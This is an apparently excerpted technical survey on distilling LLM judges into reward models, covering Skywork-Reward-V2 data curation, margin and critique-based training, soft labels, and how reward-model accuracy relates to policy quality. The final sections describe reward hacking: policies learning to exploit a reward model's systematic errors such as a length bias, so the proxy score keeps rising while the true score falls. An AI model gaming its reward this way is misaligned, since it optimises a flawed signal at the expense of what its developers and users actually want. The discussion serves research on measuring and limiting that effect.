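For general conversation, the second signal usually has to come from people. *Skywork-Reward-V2*, released in July 2025, describes the largest published effort of this kind. Its developers collected 40 million existing answer pairs from more than 40 public sources and used people and language models to decide which labels to trust.

The first stage covered about a million pairs in eight rounds. Fewer than 20 annotators labelled some of the pairs by hand over about nine months. They followed written guidelines and could consult search engines and language models, but had to make the final decision themselves. In each round, the developers trained a reward model, tested it on the human-labelled pairs, and searched the collection for more pairs like those it had got wrong. Several language-model judges then labelled the new pairs, and the developers combined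 their repeated verdicts. The judges' prompt for each pair included up to eight similar pairs with their human labels.

The second stage used no new human labels. The developers trained a separate reward model only on the human-verified pairs. They kept an existing label if both that model and either the judges or the best first-stage reward model agreed with it. In a sample, people agreed with 86% of the labels the filter kept and with 92% of its proposed swaps of the preferred answer. With two older Skywork reward models as the filter, the figures were 71% and 60%.

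The developers then combined all the judges they had used and tested them as one. The table compares the result with the standard 8-billion-parameter reward model, trained on 26 million pairs, and an experimental version that also learned from discarded pairs with their labels swapped. (RMB is another benchmark of helpfulness and harmlessness.)

| Test | Combined judges | Standard 8B model | 8B model with swapped pairs |
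|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 93.9 | 96.4 | 97.8 |
| RewardBench 2 | 83.2 | 84.1 | 86.5 |
| PPE, human votes | 75.7 | 77.3 | 79.8 |
| RMB | 82.6 | 86.4 | 89.3 |
| RM-Bench | 89.0 | 92.8 | 96.0 |
| PPE, correctness | 89.6 | 83.4 | 87.2 |
| JudgeBench | 87.8 | 80.0 | 83.4 |
| Average | 86.0 | 85.8 | 88.6 |

Only the experimental version has a higher average than the judges. The standard model matches them, while the smaller models in the series and the 8-billion-parameter one built on Qwen3 (79.3) score well below them.

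Both versions in the table score lower than the judges on PPE's correctness pairs and on JudgeBench, probably because a judge can work out the solution before choosing. Results for o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, support this explanation. On JudgeBench it scored 74.8 at its low reasoning setting, 81.9 at medium and 86.2 at high. At the high setting, it scored 11 points higher than the experimental reward model on reasoning questions and 14 points higher on coding, but 12 points lower on knowledge questions, where extra reasoning is presumably less useful. JudgeBench has only 350 pairs, so these subject scores are rough.

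### Where Skywork's advantage came from

The developers' experiments suggest that averaging out the judges' noise doesn't explain how the reward model overtook them. If it did, the judges' labels alone should have been enough. In the one-round test described earlier, the judges' labels alone added only 0.1 points, which could be chance, while human curation added 2.3. Adding similar human-labelled pairs to the judges' prompts gave a result 0.9 points higher than the judges' unaided labels did.

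A longer experiment repeated all eight rounds of the first stage without human guidance:

| Curation after eight rounds | Labels filtered | Labels filtered, discarded pairs swapped |
|---|---|---|
| Judges and reward model only | 74.2 | 74.5 |
| With human guidance | 79.0 | 83.0 |

Training on the same pairs without curation gave 72.2. The judges therefore added at most 2.3 points, about a fifth of the 10.8 that the full method added. Swapping the discarded labels added four points with human guidance, but without that guidance it lowered the score in seven of the developers' nine measurements. Swapping helps only if most of the discarded labels were wrong, and the judges alone apparently couldn't identify the wrong ones.

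The run without human guidance also ended far below its judges. The judges' scores appear to leave out RewardBench 2, and the combined judges average 86.4 on the other six benchmarks. Some of the strongest judges joined only in the final stage, so the judges used in this run were probably weaker than that, but nothing in the run suggests that the reward model became more accurate than its judges.

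The quality of the labels also makes it less surprising that the reward model outscored its judges. On pairs that people had verified, unaided judges matched the human label 75% of the time for objective questions and 63% for subjective ones. With human curation and similar human-labelled examples, the figures rose to 93% and 84%. People working without language models reached 81% and 76%, so the judges also contributed. The reference labels came from the same annotation process, which probably favours the combined method, but the reward model still learned from considerably better labels than its judges would have produced alone.

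This result applies to the judges of 2025. The developers say that cost kept them from using the newest reasoning models throughout, and that they don't know whether stronger judges could curate the data without human help. The 0.1-point gain came from a group that included GPT-4o and several open models with 14 to 72 billion parameters. A frontier judge of late 2026 makes fewer mistakes, so human annotators have less to correct and a small reward model has a harder time beating it.

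## Which training changes bring the reward model closer to its judge?

The largest measured improvement comes from having the judge score, rewrite and write answers as well as compare them. When Zhou and colleagues did this with GPT-4o, their 3-billion-parameter student scored 2.9 points below it on RewardBench instead of 12.1. The student was still far behind on pairs in which the worse answer looks better. Training students to write out their reasoning has had mixed results. In the few tests so far, training them to copy only a reasoning judge's conclusions has worked better.

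### Matching the judge's margin

The ordinary loss ignores how strongly the judge preferred the winner, although GPT-4o's scores out of 10 already record this. The first change in *RM-Distiller* replaces the Bradley–Terry loss with a squared error:

((r_w − r_l) − (s_w − s_l))²

Here r_w and r_l are the student's scores for the winning and losing answers, and s_w and s_l are the judge's. Suppose GPT-4o scores the answers 8 and 5, and the student scores them 1.2 and 0.4. The student's gap is 0.8 and the judge's is 3, so the loss is (0.8 − 3)² = 4.84. If the student's gap later grows to 5, the loss is (5 − 3)² = 4 and training pulls the scores closer together, whereas the Bradley–Terry loss would keep pushing them apart.

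This change raised the student's RewardBench score from 70.3 to 72.7 with GPT-4o as the judge, and from 71.8 to 75.7 with Qwen3-14B. Zhou's group also tried subtracting the judge's margin inside the Bradley–Terry loss, which gave 70.4 and 72.8 with the same judges, and having the student predict each answer's score separately, which gave 74.5 and 74.0. Each figure comes from a single run, and the standard error of a difference is about 1.4 points, so the best way to use the scores is unclear. Results also varied little with human labels in *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024), where several combinations of score prediction and Bradley–Terry training scored between 92.2 and 93.7 on RewardBench.

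### Rewriting the worse answer

The second change trains the student on pairs that it can't rank by style. The judge first writes its own answer to the prompt, then compares the rejected answer with it and explains what is wrong. It then edits the rejected answer as little as possible to make it as good as its own. In the researchers' example, a user asks how to get the last element of a Python list, L. The rejected answer recommends L[0], which is the first element, and the judge changes this to L[-1]. The two versions have the same length, wording and format, so the student can only rank them by the index.

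Judges often give near-identical answers the same score. One way to avoid this is to show the judge its earlier score for the rejected answer and a record of how that answer was edited, then ask it to score the new version on the same scale. With Qwen3-14B, the resulting reward model scored 78.7 on RewardBench, compared with 75.8 when the judge scored both versions afresh.

Adding the rewritten pairs to the original ones can nearly double the training set, and the extra data could explain much of the 4.1-point gain on RewardBench with GPT-4o. It is less likely to explain the gain on RM-Bench's hard pairs, where the more elaborate answer is wrong. Adding the rewritten pairs raised accuracy on those hard pairs from 19.0% to 34.6%, whereas training the ordinary student on ten times as many instructions had raised it only from 10.3% to 13.6%.

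The student apparently came to rely less on style without getting better at judging content. Its accuracy stayed at about 62% on pairs with matching styles and fell from 90.9% to 79.8% on easy pairs, where the elaborate answer is correct. With Qwen3-14B as the judge, the student's accuracy on hard pairs rose less, from 25.3% to 30.3%.

Not every form of rewriting helps. Zhou and colleagues also tested RMBoost, in which the judge improves or degrades its own answers. The resulting student scored 75.2 on RewardBench with Qwen3-14B but 67.3 with GPT-4o, three points below the ordinary student.

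### Keeping the student's language ability

Training a language model to output scores can weaken its knowledge of language. The third change therefore keeps the student's original output layer, which predicts the next word, and trains it on the judge's answers from the rewriting step. If the judge's word probabilities are available and the two models share a vocabulary, the student also learns to match those probabilities. GPT-4o doesn't provide them, so its student learned only from the text of the answers. The loss on that text had a weight of 0.2, and the margin loss had a weight of 0.8.

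The table adds the three changes one at a time, with GPT-4o as the judge.

| Training | RewardBench | Hard chat | Reasoning | RM-Bench | RM-Bench, hard pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 70.3 | 37.7 | 81.0 | 55.9 | 13.6 |
| + judge's margin | 72.7 | 41.2 | 79.2 | 57.3 | 19.0 |
| + rewritten pairs | 76.8 | 43.6 | 89.1 | 58.8 | 34.6 |
| + judge's text | 79.5 | 51.1 | 87.4 | 61.1 | 32.2 |
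| GPT-4o itself | 82.4 | 70.7 | 75.1 | 67.6 | 48.2 |

Together, the changes close 76% of the 12.1-point gap on RewardBench. That figure somewhat overstates how closely the student matches GPT-4o, because the student scores 12.3 points higher on reasoning, which offsets its deficits elsewhere. Averaged over the other three sections, the gap shrinks from 18.1 points to 8.0, or by 56%. On RM-Bench, the changes close 44% of the gap, and the student is still 16 points behind on the hard pairs.

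The researchers also seem to have chosen the 0.2 weight based on its results on these same benchmarks. A weight of 0.1 scored 78.2 on RewardBench, and 0.3 scored 76.0, slightly below the score without the text.

### Fewer instructions, more judge calls

The student trained with the full method on 1,000 instructions outperformed the ordinary student trained on 10,000, scoring 76.1 against 70.3 on RewardBench and 59.9 against 55.9 on RM-Bench. Increasing the full method's instructions to 10,000 raised its RewardBench score by only 3.4 points. Its reasoning score rose from 68.6 to 87.4, but its hard chat score fell from 57.7 to 51.1, which offset part of the gain.

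On IFBench, the test of detailed instructions, the student scored higher than its judge. It scored 57.9% with GPT-4o as the judge, which scored 50.8%, and 57.7% with Qwen3-14B, which scored 54.2%. The ordinary students had scored slightly below their judges. The student may have scored higher than its judge because a judge can write an answer that follows every instruction even if it misses a violation when comparing two answers quickly. The judges labelled the training pairs without written reasoning, and they might do better on IFBench if they reasoned first.

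The method calls the judge four times per instruction, to score the original pair, write an answer, rewrite the rejected answer and score the result. Ordinary distillation calls it once. With 1,000 instructions, the method needs 4,000 calls, while the ordinary student in the comparison above needs 10,000. But two of the four calls produce whole answers, while an ordinary verdict is just two numbers, so the saving in money would be smaller than the reduction in calls and could disappear.

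Zhou's group tested several other methods with the same judges, sampled answers and student:

| What the student learns from | RewardBench, GPT-4o | RewardBench, Qwen3-14B | Extra judge calls per pair | Needed for each later score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The winner only | 70.3 | 71.8 | None | One pass |
| Soft labels | 71.6 | 72.5 | None | One pass |
| The judge's margin | 72.7 | 75.7 | None | One pass |
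| Each answer's score | 74.5 | 74.0 | None | One pass |
| Margin, rewritten pairs and text | 79.5 | 80.2 | 3 | One pass |
| Critiques, written by the judge | 75.4 | 78.0 | 2 | A judge call |
| Critiques, written by the student | 64.2 | 68.1 | 2 | A critique from the student |

### Training on written critiques

The methods in the last two rows are meant to recover the written reasoning that a single score leaves out. The first comes from *Improving Reward Models with Synthetic Critiques* (Ye, Greenlee-Scott and colleagues, 2024). A language model writes a short critique of each answer, and the reward model scores the answer and critique together. The paper's experiments used preference labels from people.

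Good critiques greatly reduced the number of preference pairs needed. Ye and colleagues estimate that training on 5,000 pairs with critiques from Command R+, a model with about 100 billion parameters, worked as well as training on about 90,000 pairs without critiques. Poor critiques from a 7-billion-parameter chatbot lowered the average score of a reward model of the same size. Critiques helped little when the reward model started from a model already trained on many preferences.

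In the reported results, the reward models beat Command R+ itself on reasoning and hard chat. This comparison is unreliable because Command R+ scored only 6.7% on reasoning, where guessing would give 50%. It rated each answer separately from 0 to 10, so it probably gave both answers the same score on most pairs, and each tie counted as an error.

This method also needs a new critique for every answer the reward model scores, which brings back the computation that distillation is supposed to avoid.

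In *Critique-out-Loud Reward Models* (Ankner, Paul and colleagues, 2024), the student reward model first learns to imitate critiques from the judge, Llama-3.1-405B. It then writes its own critiques of the training answers, and a scoring layer that takes these critiques as part of its input learns from the judge's preferences. On RewardBench, an 8-billion-parameter student scored 4.65 points higher with this method than with ordinary training, and a 70-billion-parameter student scored 5.84 points higher.

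The scoring layer needs to be trained on the reward model's own critiques, because those are the only critiques it receives in use. When Ankner and colleagues trained it on the judge's critiques instead, accuracy dropped significantly at both model sizes.

With Zhou's 3-billion-parameter student, the same method scored 6.1 points lower than ordinary training when GPT-4o was the judge and 3.7 points lower when Qwen3-14B was. Most of the loss with GPT-4o was in reasoning, where the score fell from 81.0 to 63.6. A model this small may write unreliable critiques and then rely on them when scoring. The critiques it learned from were also less detailed, because Zhou and colleagues asked the judge for one short paragraph, while Ankner's group asked for step-by-step feedback.

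A student can also learn to reason without critiques from a judge. *Learning Latent Reasoning Traces for Scalar Reward Models End-to-End* (Lee, Bai and colleagues, 2026) trains a 4-billion-parameter model by rewarding reasoning that helps its scoring part predict the correct ranking. The reasoning and scoring parts train together, so the scoring part learns from the kind of reasoning it will receive in use.

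Converted from the reported rank correlations, accuracy on science and programming pairs was about 86% for a reward model that writes out its reasoning each time it scores, compared with 80% for an ordinary reward model trained on the same data. Accuracy also rose from 90% to 94% on pairs designed to expose judging biases, but fell from 96% to 93% on safety. The method needs no extra judge calls, but writing out the reasoning adds computation to every score. Because the labels came from several sources, the experiment doesn't measure how closely the model reproduces any one judge.

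### Predicting where the reasoning ends

*Z-Reward* (Jin, Cai and colleagues, 2026) trained a student to copy a reasoning judge's conclusion without its reasoning. Its results are for images generated from text prompts, so they may not carry over to written answers.

The judge has 27 billion parameters and was trained on human ratings. It writes about 750 tokens of reasoning about an image, then assigns a probability to each possible score. The student, which has 9 billion parameters, receives the same prompt and image and learns to predict those probabilities directly, by minimising the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the judge's distribution. If the judge puts 20% on a score of 3, 70% on 4 and 10% on 5, the student learns to predict all three probabilities, and the image's reward is the probability-weighted average score, 3.9.

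The judge matched human preferences on 89.6% of image pairs and the student on 88.6%. The student's base model had scored 65.6% before training, so training closed about 96% of the gap to the judge. The student also produces one token per score instead of about 750.

Jin's group also trained the same 9-billion-parameter model to write out reasoning, with the judge guiding it token by token. This version scored 83.1%, 5.5 points below the student that didn't write out reasoning. The researchers suggest that a model this size can't produce strong reasoning by itself, so the judge's guidance only improves weak attempts.

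This approach needs no extra judge calls, though each call is longer because the judge reasons before scoring. The developer also needs access to the judge's probabilities, which some commercial models don't provide. A mistake in a long proof may be much harder to find in a single pass than many flaws in an image, which may be visible at a glance.

Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026) also found little benefit in having the student write its reasoning, in a study of driving decisions titled *Scaling Verification for Self-Improvement in Embodied Reasoning*. They used Claude Opus 5 to assess a driving model's explanations of its actions, then trained a 2-billion-parameter student on these assessments. The judge's scores correlated with human scores at 0.85, and the student's at 0.82. The student took 0.07 seconds per assessment and the judge took 20.9 seconds, including the time to access it over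 the internet.

The researchers compared eight versions of the student:

| Student's output | Correlation with people | With driving pretraining | Seconds, with pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written reasoning, then a score | 0.72 | 0.76 | 2.40 |
| Written score only | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.45 |
| Output layer, overall score | 0.76 | 0.81 | 0.08 |
| Output layer, separate criteria | 0.76 | 0.82 | 0.07 |

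Writing out the reasoning added only 0.01 to the correlation and took about five times as long as writing the score alone. Training on the judge's verdict for each criterion instead of its overall score made almost no difference. Pretraining on driving data, which used no output from the judge, helped as much as replacing written scores with an output layer.

The training situations mattered far more. An early version of the student had a correlation of 0.72 on ordinary driving but only 0.07 on a later set of difficult situations. After Zhou, Luo and colleagues revised the judge's criteria and retrained the student, its correlation on the difficult set rose to 0.74. Because both the judge and the student changed, the result doesn't show how much of the improvement came from better distillation.

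### Soft labels against hard ones

Few experiments compare soft and hard labels while keeping the judge, pairs and student the same. In Zhou's comparison, the soft label was σ(s_w − s_l), so a one-point lead in the judge's scores became a probability of 0.73 and a three-point lead became 0.95. Students trained on soft labels scored higher on RewardBench than those trained on hard labels, by 1.3 points with GPT-4o as the judge and 0.7 with Qwen3-14B, but both differences were within sampling error.

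The soft-label loss has the same target as the squared-error loss, because it is lowest when r_w − r_l equals s_w − s_l. The two losses differ when margins are large. If the judge scores the preferred response 6 points higher and the student scores it 3 points higher, the corresponding probabilities are 0.998 and 0.953, so the soft-label loss barely pushes the student's scores further apart, while the squared-error loss pushes them strongly. This may be why matching the margin directly gave the larger gains, though the difference was small with GPT-4o.

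Other comparisons suggest that soft labels help only if the probabilities reflect real uncertainty about which answer is better:

- Zhang, Zheng and colleagues scored each step of a mathematical solution by the share of eight continuations that reached the right answer. Soft and hard versions of these labels worked about equally well before filtering, but hard labels were clearly better afterwards. A correct step in a difficult problem might lead to the right answer only five times out of eight, and a soft label of 5/8 then wrongly casts doubt on the step.
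- In *RLCD* (2023), a 7-billion-parameter judge often gave probabilities close to even, and the reward model trained on them had very weak preferences. The researchers tried hard labels for this reason.
- *AURORA* (2025) reports that averaging a judge's verdicts over several prompts estimated the correctness of reasoning steps better than a majority vote did. This compares the labels themselves, not reward models trained on them.
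- With human preference data, *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024) found that soft labels didn't help a reward model separate similar answers, while adding a margin helped slightly.

Accuracy doesn't measure confidence, so it can also fail to show what soft labels contribute. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) instead uses the Brier score, the average squared difference between predicted and observed preferences. If the judge gives one response a 0.9 probability of being better, a student that predicts 0.55 has a squared error of 0.1225 and one that predicts 0.88 has a squared error of 0.0004, even though both students prefer the same response.

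*Preference Robustness for DPO with Applications to Public Health* (2025) lists three ways to get soft labels from a judge. The developer can read the judge's token probabilities or ask it for a number, neither of which takes extra calls, or average ten repeated verdicts, which takes nine extra calls.

### Larger students

Controlled comparisons of student size are also rare. The clearest is *JudgeLM*, where the 33-billion-parameter student matched the test labels 6.4 points more often than the 7-billion-parameter student. Zhu and colleagues also found that the largest student was more consistent than GPT-4. These students read both answers together and wrote their verdicts, so a standard reward model might benefit less from the same increase in size.

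Jin and colleagues used human ratings to train image reward models of 9 and 27 billion parameters by four methods, and the larger model was 5.6 to 9.0 points more accurate with each method. But changing what the student learned from helped more than tripling its size. The 9-billion-parameter student that learned the judge's probabilities scored 88.6%, while the 27-billion-parameter model trained directly on human ratings, without reasoning, scored 81.4%. Similarly, Ankner's 8-billion-parameter student that wrote critiques beat the ordinary 70-billion-parameter one on chat and safety, though not overall.

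*Think Twice* (2025) compares published reward models and concludes that adding parameters without adding reasoning brings diminishing returns. One 70-billion-parameter model scored 95.1 on RewardBench but only 70.9 on RM-Bench. Since the models also differed in training data, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size. A larger reward model needs no extra judge calls, but it uses more compute for every score.

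## Does a closer copy train a better language model?

More accurate reward models tend to train better policies, but not reliably. In one comparison, the reward model that scored 3.7 points lower on test pairs trained the better policy. Test pairs contain only existing answers, but a policy writes new ones during training and gradually learns to produce those the reward model overrates.

### A less accurate reward model, a better policy

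Lee and colleagues trained two summarisation policies that differed only in the prompt the judge used to label the pairs. The detailed prompt gave more accurate labels than the plain prompt (78.0% against 76.1%) but a less accurate reward model (74.2% against 77.9%). People preferred summaries from the detailed prompt's policy to those from the plain prompt's policy 59% of the time, or 55% after adjusting for length. The detailed prompt's policy also beat the starting model more often (67% of the time against 63%).

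The policies therefore ranked by the accuracy of the labels, not the accuracy of the reward models. But two policies are little evidence, and win rates vary between evaluations. For example, what appears to be the same detailed-prompt policy beat the starting model 71% of the time in the main experiment.

That experiment also compared AI labels with human labels. For summaries and helpful dialogue, the policy result is how often people preferred the policy's answer to the starting model's. For harmless dialogue, the policy result is the share of answers that people rated harmless.

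| Task | Reward model accuracy, AI labels | Reward model accuracy, human labels | Policy result, AI labels | Policy result, human labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 74.2% | 79.3% | 71% | 73% |
| Helpful dialogue | 67.8% | 76.0% | 63% | 64% |
| Harmless dialogue | 69.7% | 72.1% | 88% | 76% |

On helpful dialogue, an 8.2-point difference in reward model accuracy made almost no difference to the policy. In direct comparisons, people preferred the policy trained with AI labels 50% of the time for summaries and 52% for helpful dialogue. On harmless dialogue, the less accurate reward model trained the clearly safer policy. Even the reward model trained on PaLM 2 XS's labels, with 66.4% accuracy, produced a policy that beat the starting model 68% of the time. After adjusting for length, that policy and the one trained with PaLM 2 L's labels both won 59% of the time.

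The way Lee's group chose the final policies may have narrowed these differences. From each training run they took four versions that had earned high rewards, had a language model compare each version's answers with the starting model's, and read a dozen examples themselves. They could therefore reject versions that had learned to exploit the reward model. They also deleted stray symbols, such as extra full stops, that the policies had added to their summaries.

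### Labels from a higher-scoring model

Melikidze and colleagues found a similar mismatch in 2026 when choosing a model to label their data. The 8-billion-parameter Skywork-Reward-V2 scored 83.9 on RewardBench 2, and their prompted judge, Qwen3-235B, scored 74.4. But in early experiments, using Skywork's scores as labels made the fine-tuned chatbots significantly worse, so they kept the judge. They don't report the size of the decline or explain it.

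About five-sixths of Skywork's lead came from two of the benchmark's six sections. It scored 65.6 to the judge's 36.9 on precise instructions, and 98.3 to 79.2 on recognising answers that stay on topic. The judge did slightly better on factual questions. This lead may not help much with ordinary pairs, where both answers address the question and neither has to satisfy an unusual constraint.

The same project shows that a dataset can train a good reward model without training a good chatbot. The researchers trained reward models and chatbots on each of ten versions of their dataset, using DPO to train the chatbots directly on the preference pairs. The DeltaQwen version, whose pairs always came from the same two models, produced the best chatbot on average and by far the worst reward model. Reward model and chatbot performance were almost uncorrelated across all ten versions (about −0.08),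 but fairly strongly correlated when DeltaQwen was excluded (about 0.75).

### Where the better student helped

The clearest evidence that a closer copy helps comes from Zhou and colleagues. They fine-tuned Llama-3-8B on example conversations, then trained it further with each of two GPT-4o students, the ordinary one (70.3 on RewardBench) and the one trained with their full method (79.5). They used two sets of prompts and three reinforcement learning algorithms: PPO, the long-standing default, and the newer GRPO and DAPO, which compare several answers to the same prompt.

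AlpacaEval 2.0 measures how often an evaluator prefers the policy's answers over a reference model's, adjusted for answer length. The FollowBench column gives the share of instructions for which the answer met every constraint.

| Prompts and algorithm | AlpacaEval, ordinary student | AlpacaEval, full method | FollowBench, ordinary student | FollowBench, full method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF, PPO | 14.3 | 16.9 | 46.9 | 48.4 |
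| HH-RLHF, GRPO | 17.9 | 20.1 | 48.3 | 50.0 |
| HH-RLHF, DAPO | 18.3 | 20.5 | 48.6 | 50.1 |
| ShareGPT, PPO | 13.8 | 16.2 | 46.2 | 47.8 |
| ShareGPT, GRPO | 17.9 | 19.9 | 47.9 | 49.5 |
| ShareGPT, DAPO | 17.5 | 20.2 | 48.2 | 49.6 |

Policies trained with the better student scored higher in all six comparisons, by 1.9 to 2.7 points on AlpacaEval and about 1.5 on FollowBench. Before reinforcement learning, the policy scored 8.9 on AlpacaEval and 41.0 on FollowBench, so training with the ordinary student already produced most of the improvement. The choice of algorithm mattered more than the choice of student. Switching from PPO to GRPO with the ordinary student added 3.6 to 4.1 points on AlpacaEval, and policies trained with the ordinary student and GRPO scored higher than those trained with the better student and PPO.

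GPT-4o both labelled the training data and evaluated the policies, so the gains show that training with the better student brought policies closer to GPT-4o's preferences, including any that people don't share. On RM-Bench, the better student favoured elaborate answers much less than the ordinary student did, but the policies trained with each wrote equally long answers on average, more than twice as long as the starting model's. Zhou's group didn't train a policy with GPT-4o itself as the reward, so it is unknown how close either student came to being as useful for training as GPT-4o.

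### Choosing answers and learning from them

Malik and colleagues tested the relationship across many more reward models, including 113 in one experiment. A language model wrote 16 answers to each prompt, and each reward model selected the one it scored highest. The reward models' RewardBench 2 scores correlated strongly (0.87) with the quality of the selected answers on seven tests, including mathematics, coding and factual questions.

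The relationship mostly disappeared when the researchers used 17 of the reward models to train policies with PPO. Reward models with very low scores trained worse policies, but those that scored from 49.8 to 68.5 on RewardBench 2 produced policies of about the same quality, roughly level with a model trained by DPO on similar data. Within that range, losing a few points of accuracy in distillation would make no visible difference. As in Lee's experiments, the selection method may have evened out the results, because the researchers report the best version of each policy from any point in training.

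Some of the highest-scoring reward models barely improved the policy. They had started from a different model than the policy, though both were in the Llama family. Reward models also did worse when their training prompts differed from those used to train the policy. Malik and colleagues therefore advise developers to apply a good reward model's training recipe to their own model instead of using the published reward model. For distillation, this suggests starting the student from the same model as the policy. Zhou's group paired a Qwen student with a Llama policy, which may have held back both of their students.

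Accuracy also ignores how far apart the scores are. Razin and others, cited by Malik and colleagues, found that the spread of a reward model's scores across a policy's answers also affects training. With the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model, the ideal policy multiplies each answer's original probability by e^(r/τ), where r is the reward and τ is the strength of the penalty. If τ is 0.05 and a reward model scores the better of two answers 0.05 higher, that answer's odds relative to the other rise by a factor of 2.7, compared with about 22,000 if a second reward model scores it 0.5 higher. Both models rank the pair correctly, but the first changes the policy much less unless the training algorithm rescales the rewards.

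### Errors a policy can exploit

A student's random errors slow the policy's progress but don't reverse it. Let X be the judge's score for an answer, and let the student's score be X + Z, where Z is random noise unrelated to X. If both are normally distributed, Gao and colleagues show that each extra point of the student's score brings, on average,

Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z))

extra points of the judge's score. This ratio is always positive, so answers that the student scores higher are also better on average by the judge's standard.

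In this model, a student whose noise has the same variance as the judge's scores agrees with the judge on 75% of random pairs, and a student with a quarter of that noise variance agrees on 85%. If each student picks the answer it scores highest out of 16, the 85% student's choices would average 1.58 standard deviations above the mean on the judge's scale and the 75% student's 1.25, compared with 1.77 for a perfect copy. The 75% student could match the 85% student by choosing from about 50 answers. When errors are random, a closer copy is therefore better, but more computation can make up for a poorer one.

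Systematic errors have a different effect because the policy can learn to exploit them. In an example from Gao and colleagues, longer answers are always better in the training data, so the reward model learns to reward length. The policy then writes longer and longer answers, past the point where length helps. The reward model may have judged nearly every test pair correctly, because none of those answers was long enough to expose the mistake.

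Two reward models with the same accuracy can therefore train very different policies. A reward model that consistently overrates long answers is riskier to train a policy with than one that makes scattered errors, and it could remain so even if it were a few points more accurate. This might explain why Lee's less accurate reward model trained the better policy, though the researchers didn't test this explanation.

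### Where the judge's score turns down

Gao and colleagues measured this effect in 2022. They trained student reward models on labels from a 6-billion-parameter reward model, then optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each student. The labelling model took little compute to run, so it could also score the policy's answers throughout training. At first, both the student's score and the labelling model's score rose. Later the labelling model's score fell while the student's kept rising, so a developer who followed only the student's score would have missed the decline.

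One prompt was "What is full of holes but still holds water?" A student with 12 million parameters picked "A sponge" from 10 answers, scoring it 0.23, while the labelling model scored it 0.48. When given 100 answers, the student picked a description of a tornado, which it scored 0.90 and the labelling model scored −0.34. Results for single prompts are erratic (with 30,000 answers the student picked a pothole, which the labelling model scored well), but the averages follow smooth curves.

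If d is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the trained policy and the starting one, the labelling model's score rises above its starting value by

d(α − βd) when the student picks the best of several answers, and

d(α − β log d) with reinforcement learning.

The constant α sets how fast the score rises at first, and β sets how strongly the student's errors lower it. The researchers chose the first formula using results from selecting among up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

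With reinforcement learning, α was about the same for students of every size, while β was smaller for larger students. By the second formula, the score peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1), where the gain is βd. With invented values of α = 0.6 and β = 0.2, the peak comes at a divergence of about 55, with a gain of 1.48. Reducing β by a tenth, to 0.18, moves the peak to a divergence of about 106 and raises the gain to 1.86. Training against a slightly more robust student can therefore continue much longer before the score starts to fall. The two curves are close together early in training, so a short run would show little difference between the students.

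Closeness on held-out pairs had some predictive value here. Gao and colleagues found weak evidence for their hypothesis that two students with the same loss on held-out pairs would hold up equally well under optimisation, whatever their size and amount of training data. The held-out pairs came from the same kind of policy that the researchers then optimised, which probably made the loss more informative than a public benchmark score would be.

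The usual penalty on divergence from the starting policy didn't raise the labelling model's score at any given distance, so it worked much like stopping training early. The researchers caution that this may depend on their training settings. A larger policy, with 6 billion parameters, didn't reach the turning point any earlier.

These experiments used models from the GPT-3 family and students of at most 3 billion parameters, so the fitted constants don't apply to current reward models. They also used the labelling model's score as the ground truth. A policy could exploit a prompted judge's own weaknesses even through a student that copied the judge perfectly.

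### Refreshing the labels

Since the trouble comes from answers the student never saw, a developer can have the judge label pairs from the partly trained policy and train a new student on them. Gao and colleagues estimate the benefit by dividing a run of total distance d into k equal stages, each with a new student. If α and β stay the same and the distances add up, the total gain is

k · (d/k) · (α − β log(d/k)) = d(α − β log d) + βd log k

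The last term is the benefit of refreshing the labels. With the invented values above (β = 0.2), splitting the run that ends at the first peak into two stages would raise the gain from 1.48 to 2.50. The researchers didn't test this prediction, and they expect it to fail when the stages become very short.

Updating a reward model is easier with a judge than with human raters because new labels cost little, but Lee and colleagues consider repeated retraining time-consuming. Using the judge directly as the reward avoids outdated training data. In their summarisation test, which used PaLM 2 XS as the judge for both methods, people preferred the policy trained this way over one trained with a reward model 60% of the time.
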